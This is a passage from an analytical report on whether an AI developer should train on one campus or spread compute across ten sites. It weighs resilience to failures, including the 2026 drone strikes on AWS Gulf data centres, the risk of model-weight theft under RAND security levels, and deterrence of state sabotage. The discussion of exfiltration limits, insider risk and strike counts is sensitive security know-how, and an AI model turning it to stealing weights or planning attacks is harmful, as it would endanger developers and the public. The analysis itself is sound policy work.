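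At Microsoft's figure of 140 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, the developer with 1 GW would have at most about 510,000 GPUs, so the middle column is the closest match. Ten learners would have a goodput of about 95%, compared with 69% for data parallelism that can shrink. The difference is equal to about a quarter of the developer's compute.

The real difference could be smaller, because the simulation's rate of one failure per chip per year is deliberately harsh. Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs implies one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, 510,000 GPUs would have about as many failures in total as the 150,000 chips in the first column, where Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage is only ten points. But the difference could also be larger, because the simulation assumed that a cluster could reorganise itself in tens of seconds. If the developer needed ten minutes, as Meta did, it could hardly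 train synchronously at all, because a failure would occur about every three and a half minutes.

The failures did little harm to the model. With 1.2 million simulated chips and eight learners, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on language tests and 58.6 on image tests. A model trained with data parallelism and no failures scored 70.1 and 58.7.

However, continuing with too few learners can hurt results. In Google's test with two generations of chips, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the system went ahead as soon as one learner had reported. Waiting slightly longer for the others brought it back up to 37.0.

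The learners could all be on one campus, but if each site is a learner, the same software can also handle the loss of a site. Suppose the developer permanently loses one of ten sites halfway through a 100-day run. The other nine finish the remaining work in about 56 days instead of 50, so the run ends less than six days late. The developer would need to protect the central program that merges the learners' work, for example with a standby copy at another site. Otherwise, losing the site that hosts it would leave the other nine training separately.

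### What spare capacity costs

A developer that cannot accept even a 10% slowdown can build extra capacity. For the remaining *n* − 1 sites to supply 1 GW after one of *n* fails, each site needs 1/(*n* − 1) GW. The total is then *n*/(*n* − 1) GW, so the extra capacity is 1/(*n* − 1) of the original 1 GW.

| Number of sites | Size of each | Extra capacity | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 100% | $38 billion |
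| 3 | 500 MW | 50% | $19 billion |
| 5 | 250 MW | 25% | $9.5 billion |
| 10 | 111 MW | 11% | $4.2 billion |

With ten sites and 11% extra capacity, the developer would have its full gigawatt 99.6% of the time, up from 90% without it. To keep the full gigawatt after losing any two sites, it would need 25% extra.

Keeping that capacity idle makes little sense for training, because the developer would spend 11% more to avoid an average loss of 1%. It is easier to justify for serving users, who expect an immediate answer and may leave if they do not get one. A developer with plenty of experiments to run can use the extra chips for those and switch them to the main run when a site fails, which costs less than keeping them idle. Safety research could then lose its chips, unless the developer has a rule to protect it.

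### When one cause stops many sites

A correlated failure is the loss of several sites from one cause, such as a shared grid, a software fault or a war. Suppose a tenth of each site's downtime comes from causes that stop all ten sites at once. Every site still works 99% of the time, but the developer loses all of its compute for about nine hours a year. If failures were independent, all ten sites would practically never be down at once.

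A run that needs all ten sites loses less time when their outages coincide. If every outage affected all ten, the run would work 99% of the time instead of 90%. Simultaneous outages mainly hurt a developer that has built its run to tolerate site failures, because dropping the failed sites doesn't help when none are left.

Cloud companies plan for failures at single locations. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. The zones back one another up, which protects customers from a fire or power cut in one of them. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news report, says that the zones in a region are typically within about 100 km of one another. The AWS region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones.

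The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. About 60 AWS services were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

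w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* quotes the company's account of 2 March. Two of the three UAE zones were "significantly impaired". The third was working normally, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two. The damage affected businesses, banks and government bodies, as The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated standard recovery plans, which rely on the remaining zones to take over.

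The strikes did this without destroying many machines. Centrum.cz cites an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, about the worst-hit building in Dubai. It lists 14 racks out of service and five more affected. But the cooling had also failed, and water from the fire-fighting system had leaked into the building.

### Recovery and migration

According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged" and advised customers to move to other regions. The ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully restored. In Bahrain, most customers had left by April, when damage to a second zone took the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several more months.

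On 15 September, AWS concluded that it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally at first.

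AWS had not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE almost eight months after the first strikes, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Some reports of further damage are doubtful. Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate* reported that the city's authorities called this "fake news". On 4 April, the authorities confirmed that debris from an intercepted aerial attack had hit the front of an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. They described the incident as minor, with no injuries, according to Business Standard's *Debris from aerial interception hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City* (2026), and did not call the building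 a data centre.

In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports this as Iran's claim, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports the strike as fact. The region was already offline by then, so the claim barely affects the service record.

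The war seems to have changed plans for AI data centres too. Sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably turn its planned 5 GW AI campus into a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. A network would limit the damage from a single strike, but the same attacker could still reach all its sites, and the strikes on AWS affected two countries within days.

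### Faults that sites share

Software can stop many sites without damaging any of them. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world, and Microsoft announced full restoration two days later. Arab News' *The Microsoft global outage* reported that the company traced the problem to a fault it had introduced during an earlier network upgrade, which appeared only after a later change. England's National Health Service had to use alternative systems and paper records.

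Companies often try a change in one place before making it everywhere. This catches faults that appear quickly, but a fault that stays hidden until the next change can reach every site before it appears. The developer could reduce this risk by leaving a long gap between updates at different sites, though the sites would then run different versions for longer.

Training clusters can also share hardware faults. Salpekar and colleagues report that at Meta, a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives stopped them from saving new data and caused a growing number of interruptions. Every site with the same drives would have the bug. Mixing hardware, as Decoupled DiLoCo allows, may help.

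Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the machine or giving any warning. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. If sites average their updates, such an error at one site can spread to every copy of the model. The developer therefore needs to keep checkpoints old enough to predate the error, as well as recent ones.

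### What the Gulf outages mean for a training run

None of the damaged AWS buildings was a known frontier training cluster. Unlike a bank's payment system, a training run can stop for a week and then resume from a checkpoint. The long outages in the Gulf are therefore weak evidence of whether a run would survive, provided that a checkpoint exists elsewhere.

Keeping a copy of a training checkpoint at another site is cheap. If a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, a model with 26 trillion parameters needs about 360 terabytes. The 0.6 terabit-per-second link that might suffice for low-communication training could send that much data in about 80 minutes. A developer with one campus could therefore preserve its progress without building a second, although it would have to guard every extra copy against theft.

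Finding somewhere to continue would be much harder. Careem could move overnight because AWS had spare machines in other regions, and a ride-hailing service needs far fewer than AI training does. Only two campuses in Epoch AI's database have more than 1 GW of IT power, and both are already in use. A developer that lost its only campus would probably have to rent smaller clusters from several companies and train more slowly, or wait for repairs.

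The Gulf is a poor guide to how long those repairs would take, because new attacks interrupted the work there. Centrum.cz also reports that the war made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. Repairs after an ordinary fire in the United States might be much faster. But a three-month closure would still delay a run on a single campus by three months if the developer found no other chips. With ten sites and software that tolerates the loss of a site, closing one of them for three months would delay the run by about nine days.

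## Is one guarded site harder to steal from than many?

One site is much safer from theft than ten if thieves have to breach a site to get the weights. Data parallelism puts a full copy of the weights at each site, so ten sites give thieves ten places to steal the whole model. The number of sites matters much less if thieves can get in through the company's staff or central accounts. Spreading does protect a training run against accidents, since a fire at one of ten sites destroys only a tenth of the developer's chips.

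### Why fewer copies are easier to protect

The argument for concentration draws heavily on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts. The report urges developers to move all copies of their weights onto a limited number of monitored systems and to give fewer people access to the weights. Many other security controls depend on limiting where copies are kept, since a security team cannot watch a copy it does not know about. Guarding most copies well also does little good if a thief can steal one that is badly guarded.

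A single campus offers fewer opportunities for theft than ten would. It has one set of entrances, no long-distance cables carrying updates between sites, and probably fewer technicians. The developer can also spend its whole budget for guards and secure hardware there.

Model weights are easier to guard than most digital secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them secretly is hard. A copy of the developer's 26-trillion-parameter model would take up 13 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, a reduced precision at which models still work fairly well.

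RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop, and described how a developer might keep its weights at each level:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the developer keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres, with a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Only on servers, with the same rules for every copy |
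| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a small number of centrally managed places |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | In physically separate setups, with hardware that limits output to, for example, 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On an isolated network that lets out at most 50 GB a month, or inside special tamper-proof hardware |

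Limits on output also limit theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. At 50 GB a month, 13 terabytes would take about 22 years to leave. RAND warns that part of a model may be dangerous too, and advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. That would cut the time to about two years or less.

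Extra copies weaken such limits. RAND's 5% limit applies to each protected setup, so ten sites with identical copies could together let out half the model in a year. To match the protection of one site, the developer would have to limit each of the ten to 0.5%.

However, none of RAND's security levels requires a single site. SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, and SL4 allows several protected setups, each of which can be as large as a data centre. Ten training sites would be a loose reading of SL3's "small number", but RAND gives no maximum. Its advice is a stronger argument against uncontrolled copies than against ten sites under equally strict control.

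The experts also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, concentrating the weights would help against criminals but do little against those states.

### Ten chances instead of one

Suppose every site holds a full copy, and thieves have a 2% chance each year of breaching any given site, independently of the others. With *n* sites, the yearly chance that they steal the model is:

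1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each site has a 2% chance of theft per year, independent of the others, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 2% with one site and 18% with ten. Over five years, the chance grows to 10% with one site and 64% with ten. For ten sites together to be as safe as one, each would need a yearly risk of 0.2%.

The 2% is an assumption. RAND's experts rated the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack from 1 to 5, but these ratings don't give a yearly rate of theft for a site.

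The formula also assumes that each new site brings new attempts. A group with enough people for only one serious attempt a year must choose a target. If all ten sites were equally secure, its chance of success would still be 2%. If one site were weaker, the group would probably choose that one, so the developer's risk would depend on its least secure site. Ten sites built over several years, with different contractors and several generations of hardware, are unlikely to be equally secure. A valuable model probably falls between the two cases, since several groups may want it and some can try more than one site.

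### Staff and company-wide accounts

Some thefts would not involve breaching a particular site at all. An attacker who controls an administrator's account might reach the weights wherever they are, and so might a dishonest employee with the right permissions. The number of sites multiplies only the local part of the risk. In the next table, a single site has a 2% yearly risk in every row, and only the share that comes from company-wide routes changes:

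| Share from company-wide routes | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% |
| Half | 2% | 10% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 4% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

Ten sites are still much riskier than one when half the danger is company-wide. The number of sites becomes almost irrelevant only when local breaches are a very small part of the total risk. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, which suggests that the first row is too pessimistic about spreading, but nobody has published what share of the risk is local.

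Each new site can also add insiders, because every site needs people who can touch the machines. RAND's Security Level 3 allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with limited output. Suppose 20 people at a site could steal the model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, whether for money or under threat. The risk of theft at one site is about 2% per year. Across ten sites with 20 different people at each, the combined risk is about 18%, but it stays at 2% if all ten sites rely on the same 20 people.

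A rule that nobody may work alone reduces the risk of theft more than closing nine of the ten sites would. If a theft needs two dishonest people at the same site, the yearly risk is about 0.02% for one site and 0.2% for ten. Ten sites with the rule are about ten times safer than one site without it. The calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, which would be wrong if a foreign intelligence service recruited a whole team.

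RAND's SL5 includes a limit on how many people have access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the number, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. One way to ease the conflict is to let researchers use the model through restricted software that cannot simply copy it. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) treats the number of people present as a design choice, along with connectivity and availability.

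### The cost of guarding each site

Splitting a fixed security budget across ten sites would raise the risk at each one. If risk were inversely proportional to spending, each site would have a 20% yearly risk of theft, and the developer would have an 89% chance of losing the model each year. If risk were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, each site's risk would be 6%, and the developer's chance of losing the model would be 48%.

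A developer that spends $38 billion on compute does not have to fix its security budget in this way. If it employed 100 guards at each of ten sites, at $150,000 per guard per year including equipment, it would spend $150 million a year, or 0.4% of the capital cost. Smaller sites might also need fewer guards, since ten square sites with a tenth of the area each have only about three times as much total fence as one large square site.

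Other costs depend more on the number of chips than on the number of sites. Secure processors and shielded racks would cost about the same in total whether the chips are at one site or ten, and ten sites can share the same security software.

Skilled security staff are harder to replicate at every site. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100, including at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level hacking. One team could set the rules for ten sites, but it could not inspect them all as often as it could inspect one.

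Costs also rise steeply at the highest security level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He proposed that the US government first fund small pilot sites that only run finished models. According to him, no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a determined attack by the most capable states.

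### Whether developers will pay

A developer that can afford ten well-guarded sites may still not pay for them. Nevo argues that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not will fall behind them. He criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for comparable models.

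Competition has affected Anthropic's security commitments. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, once its models became more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. It now argues that some of the old commitments, including a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them.

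In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, a classification that requires stronger safeguards even during development. OpenAI said new security standards for its research clusters had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If each cluster needs such work separately, a developer with ten sites would face more of these delays than one with a single campus.

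Outsiders can verify little of this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, but reviewing a report does not test a site's defences. RAND has since outlined ways to check developers' security, including government-enforced standards and certification by an industry group.

Common standards for AI data center security are at an early stage. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A NIST workshop agenda from that month included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a proposed standard for SL5 (NIST, 2026). Inspectors could check one campus more easily than ten, so a developer that wants to prove its security has another reason to concentrate.

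### Cables between guarded sites

The proposed SL5 standard comes close to ruling out the developer's ten-site run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Systems that meet the standard are meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

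Under the draft, any machine that uses the weights directly must be inside a "weight enclave", a closed network within a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities, but it may not connect them directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and anything larger must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by courier.

These rules conflict with any long-distance training that needs a fast network. Even the 0.6 terabit-per-second link that might suffice for low-communication training could carry a full 13-terabyte copy of the model in about three minutes. RAND's example of 5% a year averages about 0.17 megabits per second, less than a three-millionth of that link's speed.

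A courier could carry the data easily, but the sites would have to train alone for too long between exchanges. At about 8 seconds a step, a site completes nearly 11,000 steps in a day, whereas the Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B experiments went only 24 or 30 steps between exchanges. No published result discussed here suggests that pretraining would work with daily exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might.

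The draft SL5 standard also says that distributed training may be infeasible under its rules, and asks for evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough. If they could, the standard might allow distributed training. For now, the draft gives a developer that wants SL5 a strong reason to use one campus. The reason is weaker for a developer aiming at SL3, because SL3 does not put the same limit on every connection.

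### Splitting the weights between sites

Ten sites could be safer than one if none of them held the whole model. Suppose each holds a different tenth, with a 2% yearly chance of an independent breach. The result depends on how many pieces a thief needs:

| Pieces needed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 18% |
| 2 of 10 | 1.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.09% |
| All 10 | Practically zero |

Splitting the weights across ten sites makes the developer more than 20 times safer than keeping a full copy at a single site if thieves need at least three pieces, but the advantage almost disappears if two are enough. According to RAND, a portion such as a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist partly of separate "experts". Splitting also doesn't protect against someone with access to all ten sites.

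This arrangement has major practical drawbacks. In training, every batch would have to pass through all ten sites and back. Losing any one site would stop the run, so spreading the compute would no longer protect the run against failures.

Serving users would be slow too. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and a 1,000-word answer has about 1,300 tokens. If each token had to travel through ten sites on a 4,800 km ring, signal travel time alone would add about 32 seconds to an answer that normally takes ten seconds.

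Splitting works better for stored copies, because no chip has to use them. A developer with one campus could divide an encrypted backup checkpoint between two other sites, or keep the backup at one and its key at the other. A thief would then have to breach both sites, and the developer could still restart its run if it lost the campus.

Confidential computing gives copies in use some of the same protection. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot simply read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, but warned in 2024 that it was not ready for production and that the GPU versions did not protect against physical attacks. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial chips.

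### Copies that serve users

Once a model is on the market, its developer may have copies in many data centres. Lee (2025) observes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that companies are building training centres in remote areas near power plants, while centres that serve users can be closer to cities. Some may be abroad, where foreign governments could add to the risk. Putting all training on one campus would not remove these copies.

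Suppose the developer serves its model from 20 other sites. The yearly risk of theft would be:

| Copies outside training | One training site | Ten training sites |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the model is unreleased | 2% | 18% |
| 20 serving sites with a 2% risk each | 35% | 45% |
| 20 serving sites with a 0.2% risk each | 6% | 21% |

In the second row, concentrating training still reduces the risk by about ten percentage points, but the developer would gain more by protecting its serving sites. In the third row, the serving sites are protected, and the training sites again make up most of the risk. The objection that serving already spreads the weights is therefore strongest when a developer guards its serving sites badly.

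Serving sites are also easier to lock down, because users need only the model's text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how confidential computing could protect the weights and users' data during serving. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on the model's outputs that aims to make stealing the weights undetected take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

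RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and claims that developers can build SL5 serving sites now with proven technology. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their fixed software, few connections and restricted access would make them difficult to use for ordinary commercial services. If output were limited to 5% of the model's size a year, one copy of the developer's 13-terabyte model could send out only about 300,000 uncompressed 1,000-word answers a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* shows how compression could fit more answers within such a limit, since text compresses much better than weights do.

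The objection doesn't apply to unreleased models, which can be the ones most worth stealing. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, keeping the copies at one site instead of ten cuts the risk of theft during that period from about 10% to 1%. Thiergart and colleagues' main case is a developer like this, one that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best models internally than by serving customers with them.

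But the developer has to concentrate more than pretraining to get this benefit. The weights spread long before release if the developer uses machines in other regions to generate answers for reinforcement learning or to run researchers' experiments on the model. A separate site for safety research would also need a copy.

### When the only site is breached

A single campus may hold every model the developer has, along with its training data and research code. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that AI data centres attract capable states as well as sophisticated insiders, and that the threat grows as models improve. Putting everything in one place could therefore raise the risk of theft there above 2%. If it rose to 18%, the campus would have no advantage over ten sites that stayed at 2%. A campus that is easy to find may also be a tempting target for physical attack.

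Spreading limits the loss only if the sites hold different things. If all ten have the same model, breaching any one exposes it. Suppose the developer has ten equally valuable projects and can either keep them all on one campus or put one at each of ten sites. It can expect to lose 0.2 projects a year either way. On one campus, though, it has a 2% chance of losing all ten at once, while on ten sites that chance is negligible. Frontier developers' projects are rarely equal in value, and a thief who wants only the newest model would need to breach only the site that holds it.

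Some secrets can also leak without anyone breaching a site. RAND found that the risk to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind better training methods, comes largely from people. A researcher can remember an idea and explain it to someone else. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving people only the information they need.

The developer can apply the same principle to weights on a single campus. It could keep its models in several enclaves with different staff and no shared accounts, so that breaching one would not expose the others. The guards and the outer fence would still protect all of them, and the chips in each enclave could still train together at full speed. But a training run that needed the whole gigawatt would have to join the enclaves, removing the separation between them until the run ended.

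## Does spreading compute deter attack or provoke it?

Spreading compute over ten sites makes a military attack on it harder to complete. But spreading may also alarm a rival state, which has more to fear from an AI project if it cannot stop it. Which effect matters more depends on why someone would attack.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an attack would fail, from deterrence by threat, which convinces it that a certain act would bring a painful response. A government can use denial to protect its data centres, and its rival can threaten those data centres to discourage a bid for AI dominance. Spreading compute across ten sites makes it harder to destroy, which strengthens the government's denial and weakens the rival's threat.

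### How many strikes it would take

Suppose one successful strike closes a site, whatever its size. A developer with one campus would lose all its compute to the first strike, while a developer with ten equal sites would still have 70% after three. If those three strikes came halfway through a 100-day training run, and the software could continue without the lost sites, the second half would take 71 days instead of 50.

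A longer delay takes many more strikes. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about sabotage between states, counts sabotage as effective if it sets a country's AI development back by at least six months. To delay this run by that much, an attacker would have to close eight of the ten sites. If each strike has an 80% chance of closing its target, independently of the others, the attacker's chances are:

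| Strikes on each site | One campus | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% (1 strike in total) | 68% (10 strikes in total) |
| Two | 96% (2 strikes in total) | 99% (20 strikes in total) |

The table is based on the assumption that a developer could not find other chips for six months after losing its only campus. On these numbers, an attacker would need about ten times as many strikes to be as confident of success against ten sites as against one, though an attacker with plenty of missiles could still succeed. A government willing to risk two strikes on a rival's territory might not risk twenty, because twenty would look like the start of a war.

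Air defences narrow the gap, because a government can concentrate them as well. Without defences, an attacker would need one strike to close a single campus and eight to close eight of ten separate sites. Suppose the government has ten batteries, each able to stop one strike, and that every strike they miss succeeds. If all ten guard the campus, the attacker needs 11 strikes to close it. If each of the ten sites has one battery, the attacker needs two strikes per site, or 16 to close eight.

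The ten sites must also be separate targets in practice, because one strike on a shared grid or network could stop several of them.

### From bomber bases to data centres

The argument for spreading targets goes back to the Cold War. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter led a RAND study of where the US Air Force should base its bombers. The Air Force planned to operate many of them from overseas bases within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Wohlstetter's team found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground, and recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. In 1959 he argued more generally that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it to strike back.

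Planners later applied the same idea to missiles. Under President Carter, the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles. The Reagan administration dropped the plan in 1981.

Unlike a surviving missile, which deters attack because it can destroy the attacker's cities, a surviving data centre can only go on training. Any retaliation would come from the government's armed forces, which could retaliate just as well if the developer had lost its only campus. Spreading compute therefore adds to deterrence by denial but hardly at all to the threat of punishment.

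Data centres are also less self-sufficient than missiles, because a training run needs electricity and cooling for months, while a missile in its silo needs little from outside before launch. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out that an attacker can target the local power, water and data links instead of the data centre itself. A developer has one advantage over an air force, since it can cheaply keep a copy of its latest checkpoint elsewhere.

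More important for the question of provocation, a training run that survives an attack gets closer to whatever the attacker wanted to prevent, whereas a missile that stayed in its silo left the Cold War balance unchanged.

### Attacks meant to punish

According to the Modern War Institute essay, Iran's strikes on data centres in 2026 let it punish important US companies and the regional organisations that kept data with them, and threaten further attacks if its demands were not met. The strikes had little to do with preventing an AI breakthrough. Iran also declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle.

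The list named companies, so a company on it could not avoid being a target by dividing its compute among more sites within Iran's reach. Each site would matter less, but Iran would have more to choose from and could attack the least defended. A developer with a campus in the Gulf would gain more by moving that compute out of range than by splitting it among ten sites in the region.

Vogt and Kollars expect the largest campuses to become strategic assets that governments have to defend, because these sites concentrate great economic and military value in a few fixed places. One proposed campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline. Vogt and Kollars add that countries as large as the United States and China can keep most of their data centres at home, where national borders protect the sites from all but the most aggressive attacks.

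The case for leaving data centres vulnerable applies to conflicts in which each side fears that the other will use AI to dominate it. A vulnerable campus has no stabilising effect against an attacker who wants to cause economic damage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage those bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

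The argument starts from what a state could do with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. With sole control of it, a state might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to do so. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system, so either way they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

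Rival states could probably sabotage a frontier AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A state that expects sabotage should therefore see little point in a bid for dominance.

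*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly serious responses. Spreading the developer's compute affects some of them much more than others:

| Response | What changes with ten sites |
|---|---|
| Espionage | More places to watch, but little difference to a spy inside the company |
| Covert sabotage | Little, if the sites share software and staff |
| Open cyberattack | Little, for the same reason |
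| Physical attack on data centres | About ten times as many strikes |
| Wider hostilities | Almost nothing |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks on AI facilities. They compare themselves to the analysts who described MAD during the Cold War without advocating nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM may soon exist anyway and that governments should make it more stable.

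### Why leave data centres vulnerable?

MAIM depends on each side remaining able to stop the other's AI work. If one side fortified its data centres, the other might decide to attack before the work was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country with a good shield might have been tempted to strike first, and its opponent would have built more missiles to get through it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest similar understandings against fortifying AI data centres.

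They also advise building large data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos. An attack would then kill fewer people, which should make it easier to prevent a wider war. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from other critical military and civilian infrastructure.

Companies are already moving in that direction for other reasons. The Modern War Institute essay reports that 67% of new US facilities are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. But a remote campus with its own power plant fits Delaney's advice better than ten sites chosen for spare capacity on existing grids, because an attack on those grids could also cut off power to homes and hospitals.

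Putting a data centre deep underground might protect it from missiles, but *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that construction would take three to five times as long. If an ordinary campus takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. That is a delay of at least four years, and in four years the computing capacity of the largest site would double almost seven times if it kept growing at the pace Epoch AI has measured since mid-2024. That pace may not last, but even half the delay would put a developer in a race at a serious disadvantage. Rivals would also have years to notice the construction and respond.

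Some Americans have proposed a national project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project and perhaps located in the desert. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose the idea, although the location fits their advice about remote sites. Nobody could hide a project of that size, and the three argue that a rival would see it as a bid for lasting superiority and try to stop it. They think the project would be dangerous mainly because of its purpose, which would not change if the government divided it among several sites.

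### What hardening looks like from outside

Hardening means making a site more difficult to damage or enter, for example by burying, guarding or defending it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state goes ahead anyway and also rejects demands for transparency and negotiations, its rivals will have ample evidence of hostile intentions and could justify stronger action.

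Two essays would give a Chinese official some reason for such suspicion of a fortified American network. In one, Delaney lists steps for people who would rather see the United States race than accept limits under threat of sabotage, and the first is to harden data centres in advance and invest in distributed training. In the other, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option, in which the United States could harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for outsiders to judge, and commit itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky but say that it keeps open the possibility of a decisive US victory.

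The developer's ten sites are harder to interpret. It might have chosen them because ten small grid connections were available sooner than one large one, or because it wanted its training run to survive a fire. The UAE's reported plan to split up its AI campus also has a defensive purpose. Bunkers, missile defences and undeclared buildings would be much harder to explain by commercial reasons such as the price of electricity.

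Ordinary physical security should cause less alarm, because guards and fences can keep out most thieves and terrorists while leaving a campus vulnerable to another state's missiles.

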